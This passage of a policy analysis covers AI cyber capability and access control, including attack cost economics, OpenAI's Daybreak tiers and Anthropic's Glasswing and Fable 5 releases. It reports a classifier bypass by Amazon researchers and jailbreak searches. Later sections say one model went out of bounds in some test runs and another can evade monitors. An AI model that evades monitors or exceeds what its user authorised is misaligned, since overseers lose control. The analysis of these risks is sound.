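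GPT-5 cost $3,476 to run on all the contracts, or $1.22 each. The attack would have brought in an average of $1.30 per contract, for a total profit of only $218. The success rate was about 1 in 1,400. Few people would read 1,400 contracts in the hope of earning $1,847, but a program can do it as long as each reading costs almost nothing.

The margin was so thin that small changes could have reversed it. The $3,476 cost did not include the researchers' labour. One of the flaws would have brought in about $2,500 on the day of the test, but nearly $19,000 at its peak a few months earlier. An unknown attacker exploited the other flaw four days after the agent found it and took about $1,000. An attacker could have spent less by skipping contracts that were unlikely to have flaws. Models were also becoming more efficient, with the median number of tokens per successful exploit falling by 70% over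 four generations of Claude models.

More recent cost figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Forkast reports that Quantro Security, a security vendor, put the median cost of a verified proof of concept (a demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw) at $2.83 in July 2026, and the median time at 11 minutes. That cost covers only computing in a controlled setting, not the rest of an attack. In AISI's work with Irregular, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, successful or not, and a few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run.

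Searching for a new flaw in well-tested software can cost much more, because the searcher also pays for the failed attempts. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* cites a case in which Claude Mythos Preview made 1,000 attempts, for less than $20,000 in total, and found a bug that human reviewers and automated tests had missed for 27 years. A government or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford that many failures, though a teenager probably could not.

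The cost of a successful attack does not fall with every model release. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 cut the cost per success on its multi-stage attack scenarios by a factor of 2.7 compared with GPT-5.4, but that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

### Attempts that fail together

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that they are independent, and often they are not. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts because 5% of targets have a flaw that it always finds, and the rest have none it can find. Sixty attempts per target would then compromise no more targets than one attempt would. If instead the model had a 10% chance per attempt against half the targets and no chance against the others, its average would still be 5%, but sixty attempts per target would succeed against about 50% of targets, not the 95% that the formula gives.

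AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 are consistent with something in between. According to OpenAI, the model succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks. If every attempt had had that same independent chance of success, the model would have solved 99.6% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but it solved 90.5%. One would expect such a gap if some tasks were beyond the model, though the margins of error are wide enough that it could be due to chance.

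Extra computing can also be wasted within a single run. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. As they allowed longer runs, this cost first fell because more runs succeeded, and then rose. By then they were mostly paying for runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or was following a dead end.

High volume seems to help attackers least against hard targets. In one OpenAI test, a model spends days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, along many parallel lines. Both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found promising flaws, but neither turned one into a complete working exploit without human help. OpenAI concluded each time that the main bottleneck was judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them, "not breadth of search".

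Opening more sessions does not give an attacker better judgement, but a newer model may. GPT-5.6 Sol made progress with a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, a rating neither of these models reached. Once developers remove this limit by improving their models, the number of sessions an attacker can run matters more.

Live targets pose a different problem because defenders may be watching. Heelan separates work that an agent can do offline, such as building an exploit against its own copy of a program, from work inside a victim's network. A failed attempt offline uses only tokens, but a mistake in the network may alert the defenders, who can remove the intruder and perhaps expose the whole operation.

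In another invented case, each attempt on a live network has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection, and detection ends the attack. Detection is then twice as likely as success to come first, so the attacker's overall chance of success can't exceed one in three, even with unlimited attempts. The attacker can still try other networks, unless the defenders warn each other, so volume again helps more across many targets than against one.

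Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol weak at coordinating operations, keeping them hidden and making decisions under time pressure. An attacker needs these skills once inside a defended network, so the strongest laboratory evidence for automation at scale concerns finding flaws and building exploits, not complete intrusions.

### Checking the results and getting paid

A model that works on thousands of targets also produces many false reports. In the Chrome extension test, about two in three reports were wrong, and the researchers had to check every report themselves. At that rate, the criminal group in the invented example would have to sort through about 570 reports to find its 200 real openings. If each report took an hour to check, the work would take about 71 working days.

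Checking by hand stops being a bottleneck when a program can do it. Heelan argues that exploit development suits automation because a simple test can show whether an exploit works. Xiao and colleagues counted an attack on a contract as successful if the attacker's balance rose by more than a set amount. Checking by hand was a serious burden in early 2025, but it is unlikely to hold attackers back for long where success is this easy to define.

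Turning access into money may be harder to automate. Someone may have to negotiate a ransom, find a buyer for stolen data or move the proceeds without getting caught. If this costs m per success, the condition for profit becomes p × (V − m) > c. In the example, where computing costs $5 per target, the attack stops being profitable when m passes $750. Time can be as much of a problem as money. If each of the 200 victims took two days of someone's work, collecting would take 400 working days, almost as long as one person would have needed to attack the whole list by hand.

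Carlini and colleagues think models will help with this part too. In one experiment, a model read half a million emails from the energy company Enron and correctly identified an employee who was having an affair, information a criminal could have used for blackmail. Only the most capable model they tried could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. Finding the material is also only a small part of blackmail, because the criminal still has to get a frightened person to pay.

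They also had a model operate a bank's website and order a $500 transfer, using about $3 in tokens. But they acknowledged that a real theft would have failed, because the bank asks customers for a second confirmation before it sends money to a new recipient. Defences like this protect people no matter how many attempts an attacker makes.

Smart contracts are an exception, because the exploit itself delivers the money. The condition for profit also does not apply to spies or saboteurs, who may be willing to spend far more on a target than a thief could make from it. Higher prices will deter few of them, so restrictions on them matter mainly if they limit the number of targets or cause delay.

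### How much of the volume depends on the API

The case for restricting the API is weaker for a single long run than for thousands of short ones. A coding agent can work on one target for hours without the API. Heelan ran only four agents at a time on his hardest task, and a skilled attacker with a few subscriptions might manage something similar. Scanning thousands of contracts, extensions or companies is much harder without either API access or many accounts.

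Spending caps can also limit the volume of attacks, even when the API is open. At about $10 a run, the lowest cap in OpenAI's September 2026 table, $100 a month, would allow ten runs like AISI's. The highest, $200,000, would allow 20,000. In the invented example, a new customer with the lowest cap could attack only 20 businesses a month and expect a success every two or three months. A provider could prevent much of the cheap mass attack by controlling who reaches the higher caps, without closing the API to everyone else. This protection would be weaker if the attacker could open many accounts or take over someone else's.

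No such limit applies to an exploit once the attacker has built it. An exploit is ordinary software, so the attacker can copy it and run it against any number of computers with the same flaw without sending another request to a model. If one $150 run produces an exploit for a program with a million users, the provider may see only a single customer doing a few hours of work. Restricting the API therefore reduces harm most when the model has to do new work for every victim, as it does when each company has its own badly written website, and much less when the attacker needs to find only one flaw in widely used software.

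## The case for opening the API to identified users under monitoring

The hypothetical criminal group could attack 10,000 small businesses because it automated the work. A security team protecting the same businesses would also need automation, because reading each company's code, testing each suspected flaw and writing repairs is far too much work to do by typing into a chat app. Closing the API to everyone takes automation away from both attackers and defenders. Supporters of identified access would rather have the provider ask who is sending the requests and for what purpose.

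OpenAI argued for giving identified users monitored access in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". There are too many defenders to review one by one, so OpenAI wanted to automate the checks and base them on objective criteria. Central decisions may also be inappropriate because they give one company a lot of power over everyone else's security.

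OpenAI sets out its strategic argument in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy plan from the same month. The company expects advanced cyber capabilities to spread around the world whatever it does, as competitors catch up and downloadable models improve. It also points out that criminals can already do real harm with mid-tier models. In its view, the leading developers have a temporary advantage, which benefits society only if defenders use the models to repair systems before it runs out. OpenAI therefore rejects both unrestricted release and confining the models to a few chosen partners, and calls its own position "controlled acceleration".

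Much of the case for opening the API depends on how soon other developers will have the same capabilities. If they needed five years, a provider would have time to start with a few partners and widen access slowly. If they needed six months, each month of delay would use up a sixth of the lead. OpenAI earns money from wider access, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the shorter estimate.

### What defenders do with automation

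OpenAI's best evidence that defenders benefit from volume is its own work. OpenAI says that by April 2026 its product Codex Security, which monitors a customer's code and proposes repairs, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities. In November the company said it had used a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

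The project cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per vulnerability, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is cheap for a flaw in the Linux kernel.

Finding a flaw protects no one until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Accounts differ on how many of the flaws OpenAI found have been fixed. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers with proposed patches, while The Vanguard USA, relaying the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched all the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's results have also had little independent checking.

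OpenAI's researchers didn't need outside access to run this project, so it shows that automation can help defenders, but not how much thousands of outside customers would gain. The evidence from customers is thinner. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said an earlier specialist model had finished work in under a day that older models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. But OpenAI had given his company early access and published his praise in its launch announcement.

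An open API isn't enough for these customers if the model refuses their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. People who hold the second view therefore want identified users to have both API access and fewer refusals.

### Borrowing from banks

The usual model for this kind of vetting is the know-your-customer check in banking. A bank establishes who a customer is and what the account is for, then watches whether the transactions fit. For example, it will question a bakery that starts to receive large transfers from abroad. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly lists limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users as one of its defences against misuse.

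An AI provider can verify a company's identity, ask what security work it does, and then check whether its requests match. For example, a company that says it reviews its own code should not be testing someone else's servers. This monitoring matters as much as the identity check, because a criminal can pass the check with valid identification.

The comparison with banks is limited because banks have legal duties to carry out these checks and have had decades to develop them, whereas OpenAI designed its programme itself and can change the rules when it likes. A bank can also see both ends of a transfer, while an AI provider sees the request and the output but may not know who owns the system that the customer is testing.

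A more detailed theory comes from Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues (2025) in *Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. They propose "differential access", which means arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They describe three approaches, each stricter than the last:

- **Promote access.** For capabilities that carry little risk, the developer makes them widely available and actively helps defenders to adopt them.
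- **Manage access.** For riskier capabilities, the developer sets up tiers and gives users more as they show who they are and why they need it.
- **Deny by default.** For the riskiest capabilities, the developer refuses everyone except a small number of trusted defenders.

Defenders get priority under all three. The paper argues that some defenders should have even a capability that is too dangerous for general use, so that they can prepare for when attackers get something similar.

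OpenAI's programme now contains some of each approach. It promotes access by giving security teams free or subsidised credits, and manages access through tiers. For GPT-6 Cyber, it began with something close to denial by default. So a provider can favour managed access for most of its models and stricter limits for its best one.

### From an identity check to a security programme

OpenAI started checking the identities of API customers before it had a programme for security work. In April 2025, according to TechCrunch, it introduced a "verified organization" status that customers might need in order to use its most advanced future models on the API. Someone at the organisation had to show a government identity document, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This made it harder to open accounts in bulk, but OpenAI still did not learn whether a customer had a good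 reason to look for software flaws.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Individuals who verified their identities through an automated process would face fewer safeguards on security work, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. OpenAI still barred trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission. It also committed $10 million in API credits to defenders, so it expected some of them to work through the API from the start.

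In April OpenAI widened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. It could also analyse software without the source code, working from the compiled form in which most programs reach their users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who can use the most sensitive capabilities.

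The first participants were mostly large companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies. Eight are banks or other financial firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and most of the rest are technology or security companies. OpenAI also gave API credits to some smaller specialists, such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits, and let the American and British government testing bodies evaluate the new model.

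OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity programme, in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Trusted Access for Cyber became the part of Daybreak that controls who gets access to what. On 10 August, OpenAI split this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released another specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to Red customers.

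A day later, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced both tiers on Amazon Bedrock, which offers Amazon's cloud customers models from several developers. In April, OpenAI had warned that it might restrict permissive models on third-party platforms because it could see less there about who the users were and what they were doing. By August it was offering them on one such platform, though customers still need OpenAI's approval.

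On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its first specialist model with a Critical rating. At first only selected Red customers had access, including Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to IBTimes Australia. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks.

Over nineteen months, the checks became stricter and approved users got more powerful models. This follows the principle in OpenAI's April plan that more permissive capabilities require stronger vetting and closer monitoring.

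### What Blue and Red permit

The table shows model names and permissions as of late November 2026, according to OpenAI. Both change often. Mainline models are the company's general-purpose models, and "reduced refusals" means they decline less security work.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
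| Reduced refusals on mainline models | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Those four, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Specialist cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Typical work | Reviewing and repairing code | Sorting vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Authorised break-in tests, building and checking exploits |

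OpenAI recommends the Blue tier for most security teams. The Red tier is for people whose authorised work includes attacking systems, such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to try to break in. In both tiers, customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

The Blue tier mostly loosens the conversation monitor, so the model may still decline requests because of its training. The Red tier also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to decline less.

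OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login system, and reported the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
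| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still declined nearly all of them. The test deliberately uses work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue may still be useful for analysing malware or checking a patch. But a team that needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable may not be able to do so with Blue.

Much of what Red customers gained in August was a model that would do what they asked, though it was not always more skilful than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of exploit development. On another, GPT-5.6 Sol did better when both models had 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. The choice of customers matters more once the provider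 has trained away most of the refusals that help protect the public.

Blue also does not yet reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. Blue users can use GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models if their accounts include them, but only with standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals on Astra for Blue users. Independent researchers generally cannot apply for Red, so for now they have to choose between a newer model that may refuse and an older one that is more likely to help.

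### The procedure on the API

A security team that wants to automate its work through the API goes through roughly these steps, according to OpenAI's help pages from November 2026.

1. **Application.** The organisation describes its security work, the uses it has in mind and the OpenAI account it expects to use.
2. **Review of the business.** Persona, an identity-checking company, emails the organisation's contact to carry out a "know your business" check, which is the corporate version of know-your-customer. OpenAI then makes its own checks of eligibility and suitability.
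3. **Decision.** OpenAI approves the organisation for Blue, Red or neither, and specifies which models it may use and where. Approval for Blue does not include Red.
4. **Enabling a project.** API customers can divide their accounts into projects, each with its own keys. An owner of the whole organisation must turn Daybreak on for an approved project, because it starts switched off. Someone who owns only the project cannot do this, and the default project that comes with the account does not qualify.
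5. **Using the right key.** The team's program must use an API key from that project, since keys from the organisation's other projects do not carry the extra access.
6. **Choosing the access level in the request.** The program names the model it wants and sets a field called `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue`, `daybreak_red` or `standard`.

The last setting does not change the model, so a program that requests Red access but names a general-purpose model will still get that model. Typing `daybreak_red` grants nothing to a customer without approval.

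For some earlier models, OpenAI gave requests that left the field out the highest Daybreak level available to the project. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, these requests get standard safeguards. This is sensible, because a program written for something else should not get fewer refusals because its author forgot a setting.

Using a separate project partly addresses the problem of users whom the provider never meets. Suppose a company sells a code-checking tool to 20,000 programmers and also has its own security team. It can enable Daybreak for a project that only the team uses, and send the programmers' requests through another project with standard safeguards. OpenAI prohibits customers from passing on Daybreak access, but it still relies on the company to keep the two kinds of traffic apart.

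Red requires more account security. The organisation must make its staff log in through single sign-on, a central company login that an administrator can revoke. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and, by default, an allowlist of network addresses. A project with Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or outputs after processing, generally also needs Private Safety Processing to use the model.

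None of these steps keeps an approved customer's volume low. In early September, OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* listed rate limits for the tier's specialist model. They started at 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute and rose with the customer's use and spending to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute. At the top limit, a team could send a request for each of the 10,000 small businesses in under a minute. People who want to restrict the API first would find this alarming. Under the second view, approval is meant to allow this volume, since the provider already knows who the customer is.

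### Other developers' programmes

When OpenAI widened its programme in April, Axios contrasted it with Anthropic's more restrictive approach. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block. Both companies check who receives their strongest cyber tools, and in April they differed mainly over how many people should get them. OpenAI spoke of thousands of individuals and invited people to apply.

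In April 2025, Google offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, free to selected organisations, professionals and charities for research. The release was small, so it is weak evidence of how Google would handle thousands of applicants or a model with a Critical rating.

Attackers could exploit differences between the companies' rules. An applicant rejected by one company can apply to another, which may not know about the rejection. OpenAI's April plan calls for developers to share information about abuse more quickly, partly because malicious users already spread their activity across several models, accounts and platforms.

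### How good the vetting has to be

Any check will admit some attackers and turn away some defenders. Suppose 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers apply, and the check rejects 95% of the attackers and 5% of the defenders. It would admit 9,405 defenders and 5 attackers, and turn away 495 defenders.

There were 99 defenders for every attacker among all applicants. Admitting 95% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers raises that ratio 19-fold (95% ÷ 5%), to 1,881 defenders per attacker. If each defender does the same amount of good, opening access to this group is worthwhile on average as long as one attacker does less than 1,881 times as much harm.

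The API might not change this result. If automation makes defenders and attackers each a hundred times more productive, the ratio of harm to good stays the same, and so does the decision. The second view relies on this symmetry. But if automation multiplies an attacker's harm ten times more than a defender's good, the vetting must be ten times more selective. The symmetry may well fail in the short run, because an attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works, whereas a defender has to write a fix, test it and persuade people to install it.

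The example also overstates the benefit of vetting because it assumes every attacker is equally likely to fail the check. A government's hackers can set up a plausible company and wait months for approval, while a teenager with a stolen payment card probably cannot. The 5 attackers who get through may therefore be the most dangerous of the 100. Some of the 95 whom the check rejects will also use other models, so the provider prevents less harm than it appears to.

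Vetting should work better against attackers who need many accounts, because a convincing business is much harder to duplicate than an email address, and attackers lose it if the provider catches them.

### Attackers who pass, and accounts they can steal

OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the extra identification and professional information it collects are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It expects them, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk enough to justify giving defenders more dangerous capabilities.

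An attacker can avoid applying for access by stealing the account of someone who has already been approved. In response, OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login. It also turns off password logins and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, so a thief who tricks a researcher into revealing her password can't use it to log in. However, a researcher who loses all her login methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

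Honest customers can cause harm too, if the model goes beyond what they asked. OpenAI warned in August that models with reduced safeguards carried extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that the model pursues something its user did not intend. OpenAI's tests suggest that this was a substantial problem. Without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in normal use, GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber.

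These figures come from OpenAI's test conditions and may not match results at a customer's site. Still, identity checks don't reduce this risk, because it arises even when the customer is who it claims to be. API customers are mostly responsible for containing the model themselves.

After approving a customer, OpenAI can respond to suspicious behaviour by lowering the customer's quota, asking the user to log in again, moving the account to a lower tier or removing access. Continued monitoring can therefore limit the damage from a wrong approval, which one-time vetting can't do, but only if the provider notices quickly. A program sending thousands of requests a minute can do a lot of damage before anyone looks.

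### Honest people who are turned away

Wrongly rejecting a researcher is harder to notice than wrongly admitting an attacker, because nobody reports the repairs the researcher would have made. OpenAI's individual application requires a paid plan, an accepted security key and proof that the applicant is at least 18. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, so a volunteer there who maintains widely used software cannot get access, even if she has good reasons for wanting it.

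OpenAI's current practice is in tension with its April statement about not deciding centrally who may defend themselves. It reviews every request and considers, among other things, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This criterion requires judgement and seems likely to favour a large security company over someone who protects one school. If an applicant fails identity verification, OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

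The verification process has failed at least once. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it had corrected a technical fault and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and called the fault its own error, but the affected users, some of whom may have been relying on the tool, had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI did not explain whether the fault had let in people who should have failed.

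OpenAI has also tightened the rules for individuals. In August it described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals and organisations. By November individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had access to Red as an exception. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers think Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, vetting puts independent researchers at the same disadvantage that its supporters expect from closing the API.

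OpenAI has two ways to help defenders who are too small to pass the checks or use the tools, one of which is funding. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and IBTimes Australia reports that the programme will subsidise government agencies and essential service providers with limited resources. Credits help a water company that cannot afford the tokens, but they don't help a company that has no staff to run the model.

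The other answer is to work through intermediaries. In its April plan, OpenAI acknowledged that many small hospitals, schools and water companies could not operate these models themselves, and proposed to reach them through security firms and public programmes. In August, OpenAI announced an expanded partner programme in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), which lets approved security companies build the models into products and services for their own customers. Daybreak customers may otherwise use their access only for internal work.

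Intermediaries are probably the most realistic way to reach a hospital with one IT technician. They also put a security company between OpenAI and the system under test. OpenAI vets that company, which must then confirm that its client owns the systems. The hospital gets protection without applying to OpenAI, but it depends on a vendor that OpenAI has chosen and can cut off.

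## The case for keeping the most capable cyber models off general release

Identity checks and monitoring work only if the provider catches a malicious customer before he does much harm. Supporters of stricter limits doubt that providers can do this with the most capable models. If a single session can produce a working exploit for software that millions of people use, an attacker does not need thousands of requests or an API, and an ordinary subscription to a coding agent may be enough. These supporters would keep such a model off every public channel and give it only to chosen partners.

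In the invented example of 10,000 small businesses, the average target was worth $20 to the attacker, so limiting the number of targets limited the harm. Suppose instead that one malicious session in a hundred yields an exploit that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm from each malicious session is then $10 million, so even a cap of ten sessions a day would allow far too much harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

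Anthropic acted on this view on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two main reasons for keeping its model off general release. The first is that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the Linux kernel, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. The second is that Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models before long, so it wanted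 defenders to start early. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was worried about large-scale AI-driven attacks in 2026.

Anthropic made these claims about its own product, but they have some outside support. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development, the skill that matters most to the argument about single sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found a Mythos model wrote an exploit for an already disclosed Windows kernel flaw in just 31 minutes.

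Finding a new flaw can still take many attempts. One of Anthropic's main examples is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. It appears to be the bug that Mythos Preview found only after 1,000 attempts.

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own systems and open-source ones.

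Anthropic gave all the partners access to Mythos Preview through its own API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It committed up to $100 million in credits. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, four to five times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 at launch. Partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

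On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access.

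### Claude Fable 5, the version for everyone else

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) explains why the public still had to wait for access. General release would need safeguards that were both strong and precise, and as far as Anthropic knew, no AI developer had built them yet.

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were robust enough. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement unless Anthropic had decided to release the model without precise safeguards. It said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

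Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to Glasswing partners only, but the two have different safeguards. Automated classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for signs of cybersecurity work, most biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If they find any, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

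In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. In separate tests, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of blocked behaviour, and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such techniques. It aims to make them slow and costly enough to find that it can intervene "before they are used at scale".

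This partly brings back the argument from volume. If harm grows with use, stopping a technique before it spreads to thousands of users prevents most of the harm. But if one session can do $1 billion of damage, stopping the technique after its first successful use is too late. So anyone who fully accepted the reasoning behind Glasswing should have been uneasy about Fable 5.

Anthropic gave API customers full access to Fable 5 from the first day. Subscribers were to have it for two weeks and then pay for extra usage, because Anthropic was unsure it had enough computing capacity. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days on every channel to look for attacks spread over many requests.

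### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, on every channel.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

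Anthropic objected that this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing new, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

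The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. On 1 July Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's API, chat app, coding agent and office-work product, Claude Cowork. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

The suspension shows how much this kind of restriction differs from a delayed API. In February, programmers who could not get GPT-5.3-Codex on the API could still use it in Codex. In June, users had no other channel, and vetted defenders lost access to the restricted model as well as the public one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in the cybersecurity and tech industries.

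### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI faced the same choice. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given.

In tests led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an exploit that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not produced a complete exploit against such software without human help. Astra therefore seems to be the kind of model that supporters of the strict view want to keep off general release.

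OpenAI nevertheless began releasing it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, to ChatGPT users and API customers. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and now judged them sufficient. Astra refuses advanced cyber requests by default. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round these refusals, it declined 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the traffic and looks for misuse afterwards, so the remaining 8.5% is less alarming than it would be if refusals were the only defence.

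The channel still affects what happens when a second monitor, which watches for actions the user did not authorise, pauses a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops. OpenAI added this monitor to all use of Astra with tools. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers instruct it to, and that its written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did.

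OpenAI initially reserved Astra's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would have them, and that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Members of Daybreak Blue were supposed to get access next, but in late November they were still waiting.

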